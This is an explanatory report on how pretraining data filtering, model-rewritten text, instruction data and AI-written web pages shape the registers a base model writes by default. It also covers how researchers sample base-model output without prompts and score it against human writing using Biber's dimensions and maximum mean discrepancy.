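The main argument for filtering is that it raises benchmark scores. For the same amount of training, FineWeb-Edu added 2.6 points to the average score and DCLM-fasttext added 3.5. Filters can also remove misspelled, false or broken pages, which changing the proportions of registers cannot do. But benchmarks are written in particular registers too. *Gaperon* describes an experiment in which the developers hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and scored all the text with four filters. The filters that made training more efficient also tended to rank the hidden questions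 higher. Some of what these filters score as quality may therefore be resemblance to benchmark questions.

### Tuning the mixture to a benchmark

Wettig and colleagues also chose the mixture deliberately. They trained 512 small models, each on a different random mixture of formats, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a benchmark. They then fitted a regression model to estimate this result from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best estimate. No format could exceed 6.5 times its natural share, because there would not have been enough pages.

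They did this for two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam-style questions on many academic subjects, and the best mixture for it had 16.8 per cent academic writing, up from 2.7. That is 6.2 times its natural share and close to the limit, so the search might have raised it further if more pages had been available. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most sensible continuation of a passage about an everyday situation. Its best mixture had 20.2 per cent tutorials, up from 3.6, and only 1.9 per cent academic writing. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, so it makes sense that tutorials help.

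A developer who picks a benchmark therefore also picks a register, perhaps without knowing it. The mixture for the two benchmarks together had 20.3 per cent tutorials and 16.9 per cent academic writing, with almost no user reviews or advertisements. Combined with a similar mixture of topics, it raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.6 per cent, slightly more than the FineWeb-Edu filter did. Using both the filter and the mixture gave 56.2 per cent. Wettig and colleagues caution that the best mixtures are sensitive to noise and may differ for larger models.

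Olmo 3 used a similar search on a much larger scale, over topics rather than formats. The search greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software pages, and the pages with the highest quality scores were repeated up to seven times. The registers shifted as a side effect, but the paper gives no count of them.

### Web pages rewritten by models

Selection can only change the proportions of existing pages. Since about 2024, developers have also used language models to rewrite web pages in registers they want more of. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nemotron-CC project rewrote two trillion tokens, and that several recent models used hundreds of billions of machine-written tokens in pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewriting method that helped produce the seven-trillion-token training set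 of the commercial model AFM4.5B.

Rewriting mostly targets explanatory registers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers rewriting into clear, Wikipedia-like prose and into conversational questions and answers. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a German model took 84 billion tokens of pages with low educational scores and had a model rewrite each page as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, producing about 73 billion tokens. The developers think the rewriting probably removed repetition and colloquial language, so even the blog posts may have lost some of their personal voice.

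Niklaus and colleagues compared the target registers by training small models on equal parts original and rewritten text. A model trained only on the originals, which were pages with high FineWeb-Edu scores, averaged 11.8 points over twelve benchmarks. Adding Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average to 13.1, question-and-answer rewrites to 14.6, and rewrites as worked maths problems to 15.3. A model trained on DCLM, a web corpus selected with the DCLM-fasttext filter, averaged 13.8 without any rewriting.

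So the best results came from registers that look like tests. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish better data from data that merely matches the benchmarks' format. Models trained on the rewritten text also scored lower than those trained on DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, both tests of everyday common sense. Training only on rewritten text gave lower scores than mixing it with original pages, especially on common-sense tests. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of ordinary web writing.

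Rewritten text affects a model's default output more than its share of tokens suggests. Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, a dataset of 1.35 billion rewritten documents totalling 486 billion tokens, an average of 360 each. Web documents in the Olmo 3 pool average about 840. If a corpus took equal numbers of tokens from two sources with these average lengths, the rewritten text would supply about 70 per cent of the documents, and therefore of the openings a model learns to produce after an empty prompt.

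Those openings can be repetitive. When Niklaus and colleagues had the small model Qwen 3 write 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 of them began with "Problem:". Another small model, SmolLM2, followed the instructions less faithfully but produced 1,897 different openings, and its text was better for training. They used SmolLM2 for FinePhrase.

### Instruction data before post-training

Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on carefully chosen data, often called midtraining. For Olmo 3 it has 100 billion tokens, after nearly six trillion in the main stage. The developers list every source, which makes it possible to add up what a recent base model read last:

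| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32% | 11% |
| Maths, synthetic | 19% | 15% |
| Questions and answers, synthetic | 14% | 54% |
| Code from GitHub | 10% | 7% |
| Python code, synthetic | 10% | 5% |
| Reasoning written out step by step, synthetic | 8% | 1% |
| Instructions with responses, synthetic | 6% | 7% |

The sources labelled synthetic make up about 57.5 per cent of the tokens and 82 per cent of the documents. They include Flan, a collection that fits existing benchmark questions into templates, so people wrote some of the text labelled synthetic. One source, in which GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into short multiple-choice questions, has 43 per cent of the documents but only 6 per cent of the tokens. Arguments and jokes in the original discussions probably didn't survive the conversion.

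A stage of this size is less than 2 per cent of training, but it comes last, and one of the developers' tests shows that late data can strongly affect what a model writes. In short trials, they trained the model on instruction data containing a chat template's special markers, which it had not seen before, and the resulting models kept producing the markers in their answers. Scores on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 per cent to zero, largely because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When the template used ordinary text instead of special markers, the score was 46 per cent.

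The developers removed the template and put blank lines between the turns. They kept the instruction data because, in a full-length trial, adding instructions and written-out reasoning raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. The later stage that trains the model to handle long documents took about two-thirds of its text from the midtraining mix.

Olmo 3 Base is a base model in the usual sense, since it has not yet had post-training, but it has already learned from many examples of an assistant responding to a user. The possible authors z in the mixture formula therefore include chatbots, and an assistant-like reply from such a model could be an accurate prediction of its training data. Removing the template also makes these replies harder to recognise, because the model may write a user's request and a helpful response with only a blank line between them.

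### AI-written pages on the web

A developer who adds no synthetic data will still collect some from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Among English-language pages, the estimate was 32.8 per cent.

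Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same main detector, Open Pangram, on 490,000 English pages and got a much lower result. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), around 10 per cent of the pages from July 2026 had strong signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the share was more than a third. This second figure covers only pages with a known publication date, which Pew found in the code of just 10 to 15 per cent of pages.

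Much of the gap between 10 and 33 per cent probably comes from how the two groups count. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flags. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with under 500 characters of text and correct for the detector's mistakes. In its simplest form, such a correction is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of pages flagged, s is the share of AI-written pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. If a detector flags 20 per cent of pages, catches 60 per cent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, the true share is 0.18 / 0.58, or 31 per cent. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate model, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text. Their estimate is the better guide to the total, but it depends heavily on how well those error rates carry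 over from test collections to the open web.

Both groups find that AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. It is also more common on obscure sites (27.5 per cent) than on the most heavily linked ones (11.6 per cent). Commercial and small personal sites, which supply much of the web's persuasion and blogging, are therefore likely changing fastest. A filter that keeps mostly academic and reference pages could reduce the share of AI text, whereas one trained to recognise GPT-4's answers might well increase it.

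How much machine-written text a model has learned from depends on when its developers collected their web pages. Olmo 3's pages come from Common Crawl snapshots up to December 2024, apart from a small crawl that its developers ran until June 2025. Projecting Visokay and colleagues' growth rates backwards suggests that about 16 per cent of English pages contained AI text at the end of 2024, but most of the 104 snapshots in the Olmo 3 collection are older and would have had less. Models trained on crawls from 2026 will have learned from considerably more. To get a base model of human writing alone, a developer would have to use crawls from before late 2022, leave out rewritten pages and instruction data, and choose a filter whose standard of good text did not come from a chatbot.

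## Sampling what a model writes without instructions

Counts of the training text can only predict a base model's defaults. To observe them, researchers have to make the model write with almost no prompt, collect thousands of outputs and sort them by register. If the model has learned its corpus well, each register should appear about as often as it does among the training documents. Two groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 on base models with documented training data. They found a fairly close match for broad categories such as web text but a poor one for many small sources. Better-known results come from tuned models or from a model's single most likely output, so they can't show how often a base model writes in each register by default.

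### Setting up a test

The emptiest possible prompt is the start token alone. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used it in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* on base models from a collection of 92, with the end-of-sequence token for models that had no start token. Others used vague prompts instead. Kwon and Zou used their 36 topic-free openings, and Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used what they call neutral prompts in *LLMSurgeon*.

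Small changes to a vague prompt can greatly change the results. Luo and colleagues estimated models' training mixtures from their outputs. For OLMo-1B, a small open base model, the estimate overlapped with the documented mixture by 94 per cent with neutral prompts but only 23 per cent with expository ones. For Amber, another open model, expository prompts did better, with 92 per cent overlap against 79 per cent for neutral prompts. A researcher who doesn't already know the true mixture can't tell which prompts will give the better estimate.

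The chat template can also affect what a tuned model writes. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

The next choice is how to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it gives the same output every time. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Two common methods sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Kwon and Zou combined temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

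Detecting rarer registers takes more samples. If a model writes recipes 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 samples will include none. With 5,000 samples, the measured share will usually fall between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples per model, and Kwon and Zou collected 16,000, each up to 4,096 tokens long. Short samples are enough to identify the opening register, but long ones are needed to detect drift.

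Some outputs get stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou cut such an output where the repetition begins and keep the rest. Liu and colleagues drop the whole sample if a labelling model labels it incoherent, a category that includes extreme repetition and several documents run together. Dropping samples can change the mix of text types. If a model writes equal amounts of code and news, and 30 per cent of the code but 5 per cent of the news is dropped for repetition, code makes up 42 per cent of what remains.

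Finally, all these studies use another model to label the samples. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check, in order, whether a text was coherent, contained code, looked like web content, was academic, or was a book or reference material. The order affects the result, since a blog post with a few lines of Python counts as code. One of the researchers labelled 258 coherent training documents by hand and agreed with the model on 86 per cent.

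### Why the most likely text is not typical

Greedy decoding from the start token takes one run per model, so it was a quick way to check the open models of 2024. Llama 3 8B produced a templated maths question with a few lines of arithmetic and lettered answers. Llama 2 produced a programming question under a row of tags, and Mistral's base model began a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. These outputs alone don't establish that Meta trained Llama 3 on exam-style questions or that Mistral stayed with ordinary web pages.

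The check did not reliably detect such data. JetMoE was trained on selected data of this sort in a late stage, according to its developers, but its most likely output was an ordinary file of C code. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral tuned on instructions, code and maths, began a guide to building a birdhouse. Gemma only repeated its start token.

Even when the check correctly detects a kind of text, it doesn't show how much of the corpus that kind makes up. Suppose 1 per cent of the documents in a corpus are exam questions that open with "Question", and the other 99 per cent are blog posts with openings spread evenly over 5,000 different words. Each of those words then has a probability of about 0.02 per cent, a fiftieth of the probability of "Question". Greedy decoding picks "Question" and, because the template makes the following tokens easy to predict, produces a complete exam question,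 with no sign that almost the whole corpus is blog posts.

Low temperatures cause a milder form of the same problem. In this corpus, sampling at T = 0.5 raises the chance of opening with "Question" from 1 per cent to 34 per cent. Blog openings are sampled less often because they vary so much, even though blogs are far more common.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain the general point with a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. In 20 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08 per cent. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and those with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for over 53 per cent of the probability. Information theorists call this large group of individually unlikely outcomes the typical set.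 Ordinary prose belongs to the typical set, so a model produces it often even though any particular passage is less likely than a templated question, which is like the all-heads sequence.

Greedy decoding may not find the most likely text. If 2 per cent of documents open with "The" and then continue in thousands of ways, while 1 per cent open with the same ten-word template, the most likely ten words are the template. Greedy decoding misses it because it starts with "The", the more common first word.

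### Sixteen tuned models without a chat template

Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 random samples from 16 models in four families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of samples and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. The most common subject for Meta's Llama models was literature, at 9.1 per cent, followed by psychology and philosophy. Alibaba's Qwen models produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6 per cent of samples, more than any other family, and GPT-OSS almost never did. A simple classifier identified the right family from a single output 80 per cent of the time, but the right model only half the time.

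None of the 16 models was a base model. Eleven were trained to follow instructions, four were trained to reason before answering, and one was a hybrid. Removing the chat template takes its markers out of the prompt but doesn't undo the changes that post-training made to the parameters. One GPT-OSS sample labelled "programming" reads like someone thinking aloud about a contest problem and includes a guess at which competition it came from. Reasoning models write this way after post-training, so the 27 per cent can't be read as a share of GPT-OSS's pretraining data.

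Pretraining may still explain part of the pattern. Kwon and Zou scored how similarly each pair of models divided their output among subjects, with 1 meaning identical shares. The instruction and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93, despite their different post-training. But they have the same developer and could also share post-training data. Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training would require running the same prompts on the base model.

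Another difficulty for studying registers is that the labels mostly record subject. Kwon and Zou had GPT-OSS-120B name each text's discipline and a more specific topic within it, so a textbook chapter, a forum argument and a piece of code could all be labelled "programming". Exam questions are an exception, since the finer labels identify them by form. The labels are also only moderately stable. Two other models labelled a subset of the samples and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 72 and 75 per cent of them.

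The subjects also varied with the style of the opening. Maths and programming were the most common subjects after chatty openings, bare punctuation and phrases such as "Let's think step by step." Expository openings led to more medicine and biology. The headline percentages are averages over all six styles of opening.

### What repetitive output can reveal

Kwon and Zou also studied repetitive text, which researchers usually discard. They counted an output as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5 per cent of the text. Overall, 6.8 per cent of the outputs were repetitive, ranging from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. Once the repetition began, it nearly always continued to the length limit.

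The repeated phrases differed between families. In the table, polite phrases include "feel free to" and "let me know", and answer formulas include "final answer is".

| Family | Average length of repeated phrase | Repetitive outputs with polite phrases | Repetitive outputs with answer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | 26.9% | under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | 0.6% | 0.3% |
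| Llama | 218 characters | 14.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen | 250 characters | 27.8% | 6.1% |

Some Llama outputs repeated text typical of the bottom of a web page, such as invitations to follow someone on Facebook and Instagram. Most of the links were invented, but one sample contained links to real personal accounts. A DeepSeek output repeated a maths question and its solution in the format of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, with one entry from "human" and one from "gpt". Kwon and Zou point out that the model could have memorised this example or made it up in a familiar format.

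A loop shows that the model gave a phrase a reasonable probability at least once, but its length doesn't indicate how common the phrase was in training, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. The loops may be polite because of when they start. In GPT-OSS and Qwen, repetition began on average more than 6,000 characters into the output, by which point many replies would have finished. A model that has completed an answer but hasn't produced the end marker has little left to write except repeated goodbyes.

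Since the models were tuned, the simplest explanation for these goodbyes is post-training. If a base model wrote them, they would be better evidence that its pretraining data contained assistant dialogues, as the data for some recent base models does.

### Base models compared with their training data

Real base models write in more varied voices. Liu and colleagues print a few examples. Llama 2 70B wrote celebrity news about the singer Gwen Stefani. OPT-6.7B wrote a forum thread in which one person recommends getting a dog and another complains about down-votes. Pythia-410M wrote a patent application that cites earlier patents by number, and Qwen2-72B wrote an exam exercise about the price of cinema tickets. These examples are hand-picked, so they suggest the range of voices but not how common each one is.

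To check the frequencies, Liu and colleagues took models trained on three open corpora (the Pile, the SmolLM corpus and RefinedWeb) and labelled 5,000 documents from each corpus in the same way as the models' outputs. The correlation between a category's share of the corpus and its share of the outputs was 0.92 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. Style matched less well, with correlations of 0.69 for the frequency of conjunctions, 0.55 for question words and 0.21 for text length.

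These figures are weaker evidence than they look, though still encouraging. A correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together, so a model family that always wrote exactly half as much academic text as its corpus contained would score a perfect 1. The published significance levels imply that the test used 28 models, but these were trained on only three corpora, so the share of web text in training takes only three values. "Web" is also a single category covering news, blogs, forums and shops, so a model could write far too many advertisements and far too few forum posts without affecting the result.

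Luo and colleagues compare the shares themselves. They trained a classifier to recognise the sources in a corpus, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and measured how often it confuses each source with every other. They then looked for the mixture π that best explains the classifier's average output p̄ on the model's samples:

p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ

Each row of C shows how the classifier divides text from one source among the labels. With only two sources, the correction is the same as the one given earlier for an AI-text detector that misses some pages and wrongly flags others.

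The table compares the documented mixtures of two base models with the estimates from their outputs.

| Source | OLMo-1B, documented | OLMo-1B, estimated | LLaMA-1 7B, documented | LLaMA-1 7B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| GitHub code | 13.4% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Research papers | 2.3% | 0.09% | 2.5% | 0.07% |
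| Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.08% | 2.5% | 0.06% |

Luo and colleagues measure the fit as the overlap between the two mixtures, 1 − ½ Σ|α − π|, where α is the documented share and the sum runs over the sources. The overlap is 94 per cent for OLMo-1B and 95 per cent for LLaMA-1. But guessing that the training data was entirely web pages would have scored over 81 per cent for both, so most of the score comes from web pages. Research papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, came out at between a fortieth and a twenty-fifth of their documented shares.

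Part of the problem may be that documented mixtures are usually measured in tokens or bytes, whereas samples are counted in documents. If research papers are 25 times as long as other documents, 2.3 per cent of the tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the documents, which matches the samples. This can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, Stack Exchange posts, which are short, would make up a larger share of the samples than of the tokens, and books, which are very long, would hardly appear. The neutral prompts and the classifier probably distort the estimates as well.

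The match gets worse as the categories get finer. For three models trained on the Pile, with 17 sources, the overlap was 62 to 66 per cent. Full-text biomedical papers made up 16.7 per cent of the documented mixture but only 4.7 per cent of the estimate for Pythia-12B, while short descriptions of research grants made up 0.35 per cent of the mixture and 7.5 per cent of the estimate. For StarCoder and its 87 programming languages, the overlap was 30 per cent. Treating C4, a filtered web corpus, as a separate source from the rest of LLaMA-1's web pages cut the overlap from 95 to 42 per cent, because both contain the same kind of text and the classifier can't distinguish them.

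In a more controlled test, Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on data mixtures they had made themselves. The overlap was 88 per cent for a mixture dominated by web text and 50 per cent for one that was 70 per cent books. Liu and colleagues also found their weakest results on books. Because books are few but long, some of this apparent failure could be correct behaviour measured against the wrong target.

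On this evidence, samples from a base model should show the largest broad category's share of its training data to within a few percentage points, at least when the prompts suit the model. For a source that makes up 2 or 3 per cent of the data, the estimate may be off by an order of magnitude.

### What breaks the match

Truncated sampling is the easiest cause to avoid. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes up to a tenth of the probability at every token, so the loss compounds over a text. If the kept tokens had exactly 90 per cent of the probability each time, the texts still possible after 20 tokens would account for only 12 per cent of the model's normal output. The real loss is smaller, because a single token often has more than 90 per cent of the probability. It falls mainly on registers with unpredictable wording, such as fiction and jokes, and hardly at all on templates.

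The way developers pack documents for training is harder to see from outside. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, so software joins documents to fill them. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes a common method that draws documents at random from all sources, which can put code next to news. The position of the start token greatly affects what a model writes without instructions. The GPT-2 reproduction described in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) places one before every document. A model trained this way learns how documents begin, and each kind of text should appear in its samples in proportion to its share of the training documents.

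Other software cuts the joined text wherever a sequence is full. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a training framework that splits documents this way, so the next sequence begins partway through a document and has no start token. If a developer then added a start token to every sequence, the model would learn that the token often comes before the middle of a document. A random cut is more likely to land in a long document than a short one, so each kind of text's share of the samples would move towards its share of the training tokens. In the earlier example, with 800 billion tokens of essays and 400 billion of product pages, essays would go from one-third of the samples to nearly two-thirds, and many would start mid-sentence.

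Such cuts affect a lot of text, because most web documents are shorter than a training sequence and could have stayed whole. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a packing method that splits only documents too long to fit in one sequence. On the RefinedWeb corpus, this method needed 0.0024 per cent more sequences of 2,048 tokens than simply joining documents.

Even with plain sampling and careful packing, a model's errors accumulate as it writes, because it is continuing its own text rather than the corpus text it continued in training. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy, which is their average uncertainty about the next token, kept rising as they wrote. If a model wrote exactly like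 its corpus, its entropy would match its average loss on human text, which stays level or falls slightly as a text goes on. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model sooner or later draws a rare token, which puts it in a context it hardly saw in training, and that it is less predictable from then on.

Larger models are only slightly better in this respect. For the newer families, Cao and colleagues found that the gap between entropy and loss shrinks roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for articles and stories, and −0.35 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have a gap about 26 per cent smaller for prose and 55 per cent smaller for code. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning each close the gap, but both make the model worse at predicting human text, a sign that it covers less of that text's variety. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy, which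 tends to produce repetition. Kwon and Zou applied top-p to models like these, so their sampling method may have caused some of the loops they counted.

The first few hundred tokens of a sample are the best evidence of a base model's default register, and later text needs to be analyzed separately. A researcher who keeps only samples that remain coherent for thousands of tokens will probably overestimate how often the model writes code, because large models write code more coherently than prose.

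## Scoring the register of the samples

A labelling model can sort thousands of samples into news, forum posts and other categories, but the labels don't show how closely each sample resembles human writing in its category. A model's forum posts could have half as many contractions as people's and still be recognisable as forum posts. Biber's multidimensional analysis can measure such differences, and a newer method compares counts of grammatical features directly.

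### Biber's six dimensions

Biber introduced the method in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He used about 500 written British texts from 15 genres, 87 spoken texts and some letters, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*. He counted 67 features in each text and ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to use "I" and "you" often and have fewer long words. Each feature has a loading on each factor, a number that measures the strength and direction of their relationship. Biber then worked out what the features in each group do in a text and named each factor, or dimension, accordingly.

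| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Verbs such as "think", contractions, "I", "you", present tense | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she", "had gone", verbs such as "said" | None |
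| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns such as "improvement" | Adverbs, especially of time and place |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Not openly persuasive | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if", verbs such as "recommend" | None |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None |
| 6 | Information elaborated in real time | Little such elaboration | "That" clauses, "this" or "those" before a noun | None |

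A seventh factor has only one main feature, the verbs "seem" and "appear", and researchers usually leave it out. Four of the six dimensions, including Dimension 2, have no features that lower the score. A low score on Dimension 2 therefore means only that a text has few features of storytelling. The text could be a contract or a weather forecast.

A sentence such as "I don't think you'll need a coat, because it's really warm" is at the involved end of Dimension 1, while "The moisture content of raw wool depends on the relative humidity of the surrounding air" is at the informational end. On Dimension 2, "She had left her coat on the train, but she said nothing about it" is narrative, and "The fare includes one item of luggage" is non-narrative.

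In Biber's material, telephone and face-to-face conversations average more than 30 on Dimension 1. Personal letters score around 20, general fiction near zero and academic prose around −15. On Dimension 2, most kinds of fiction score between 5 and 7, while academic prose and official documents score below −2.

### Working out a score

A program called a tagger first labels each word with its part of speech, and then a set of rules finds the features. The rules have to distinguish different uses of the same word. "About" counts as a hedge in "about 30 people" but a preposition in "a book about wool". Biber's tagger is not publicly available, but *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* notes that the 1988 book describes its rules in detail, and other researchers have written programs that follow them.

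The second step is to convert most of the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so that texts of different lengths are comparable. Average word length and variety of vocabulary have measures of their own. Third, the researcher standardises each feature by subtracting its mean in a reference corpus and dividing by its standard deviation there. Without this step, nouns would swamp rarer features such as questions. The last step is to add the standardised values of the features with positive loadings and subtract those with negative loadings:

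D = Σ₊ (r − μ)/s − Σ₋ (r − μ)/s

Here r is a feature's rate in the text, and μ and s are its mean and standard deviation in the reference corpus. Under this rule, the loading determines only whether a feature is added or subtracted. "Think" and similar verbs, which have a loading of 0.96 on Dimension 1, get the same weight as prepositions at the end of a clause, which have a loading of 0.43. In some descriptions of the method, each feature is weighted by its loading instead, so it is worth checking which rule a program uses before comparing its scores with published ones.

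The scores also depend on the reference corpus. In *Help with Biber's MD analysis*, Berber Sardinha (2011) advised a researcher who wanted to place new texts on the 1988 scales to use Biber's means and, like Biber, to express counts per 1,000 words. Standardising a model's samples against their own average would always put that average at zero, however unusual the samples were.

The forum reply and encyclopedia entry about wool from earlier are short enough to score by hand:

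> Honestly, I'd just get wool. Pretty sure it soaks up something like 30% of its weight before you even notice, and mine were fine after a whole day of rain.

> Wool is a hygroscopic fibre. It can absorb about 30 per cent of its dry weight in water vapour before it feels damp.

The reply has 30 words and the entry has 23. The calculation below uses six of the 28 features in Dimension 1, and its means and standard deviations are round numbers invented for the example, not Biber's published values. "Private verbs" are verbs for thoughts and perceptions. *Conversation and speech in American English*, a textbook case study that uses Biber's method, lists "notice" and "feel" among them.

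| Feature | Sign | Mean | Standard deviation | Reply, rate | Reply, standardised | Entry, rate | Entry, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | + | 30 | 25 | 66.7 | 1.47 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Second-person pronouns | + | 10 | 15 | 33.3 | 1.56 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Contractions | + | 15 | 20 | 33.3 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Private verbs | + | 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 43.5 | 2.35 |
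| Nouns | − | 180 | 35 | 133.3 | −1.33 | 217.4 | 1.07 |
| Adjectives before nouns | − | 60 | 20 | 33.3 | −1.33 | 87.0 | 1.35 |

The reply's four positive features add up to 5.28. Subtracting the two negative features, which total −2.66, gives a score of 7.9. The same calculation gives −2.7 for the entry. The reply is more involved, as expected, but the entry scores higher on private verbs because it contains "feels". The rule counts that word even though it describes the wool here rather than anyone's state of mind. Changing "feels damp" to "becomes damp" lowers the entry's score to −7.0.

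A real score uses all 28 features and much longer texts. In a text of 400 words, one extra "feels" would change the score by only a quarter of a point.

### Comparing whole distributions

Six scores are easier to interpret than 67 rates, but they lose information. Two texts can have the same score on Dimension 1 for different reasons, one because it has many contractions and the other because it has few nouns. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps all 67 standardised features and treats each text as a point in a 67-dimensional space. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far the distribution of a model's texts is from that of human texts.

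The calculation starts from the similarity of two texts x and y:

k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Identical points have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards zero as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Nieth and colleagues set it for each register from the median distance between human texts, and used the same value for every model. The squared distance between the two collections is then

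MMD² = mean k(human, human) + mean k(model, model) − 2 × mean k(human, model)

If the two collections come from the same distribution, a text is about as similar to texts in the other collection as to those in its own, and the result is close to zero.

The measure can detect differences that comparing averages would miss. Suppose there is only one feature, and half of the human texts score −1 on it and half score +1, while all of the model's texts score 0, so both groups average 0. With σ = 1, the mean similarity is 0.57 among the human texts, 1 among the model's texts and 0.61 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35.

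Even two random samples of human text differ slightly, so the distance needs a baseline. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. With 600 texts in each set, the upper end of the 95 per cent range was about 0.0025 in every register. If a model's distance is well above this, its text differs from the human text in the reference corpus, at least in these 67 features.

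### Seven tuned models against human writing

Nieth and colleagues applied this framework to five English registers: recorded conversations from the British National Corpus, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow guides, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and BBC news. All the human texts predate ChatGPT's release. The seven models were Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 in two sizes, and Gemma 3 in two sizes. All seven were tuned models rather than base models because the prompts were instructions, which base models often don't follow.

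Each prompt described the situation in which one of the human texts was written, without quoting the text. Prompts for conversations gave details such as the speakers' ages, relationship and topics, and prompts for news gave a one-sentence summary. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 without removing unlikely tokens, and cut both human and generated texts at the end of a sentence between 400 and 440 tokens.

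Every model's distance from the human texts exceeded the baseline in every register. Conversation was much harder for the models to match than wikiHow guides. The Qwen models came closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in academic writing and wikiHow guides. Larger models were not consistently better.

On Dimension 1, the conversations written by all seven models scored as less involved than the human ones. Some of this gap may come from the task. The human texts are transcripts of people talking, whereas the models wrote dialogue from a description. People given the same task would probably also leave out many features of real talk, but the experiment didn't include human-written dialogue for comparison.

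The results for individual features are less open to this objection, because many of them recur in written registers:

| Feature | Models compared with people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Present participle clauses ("Rubbing her eyes, she sat up") | More, in all five registers | Qwen models, in stories |
| Nominalisations (nouns such as "improvement") | More, in all five registers | Qwen models, in stories |
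| Adjectives before nouns | More, in all five registers | Qwen models, in stories |
| Average word length | Longer, in all five registers | None |
| Past tense | Less, in all five registers | Llama 8B and Gemma 12B, in stories |

Nieth and colleagues print excerpts by three models and a human, all responding to a writing prompt about how a Jeep had ended up in a rooftop office. All three model excerpts contain present participle clauses, and the human one has none. Gemma 12B's has ten adjectives before nouns, while the human's has two. In conversation, all the models also overused constructions such as "the friend with whom I stayed", which few people say aloud.

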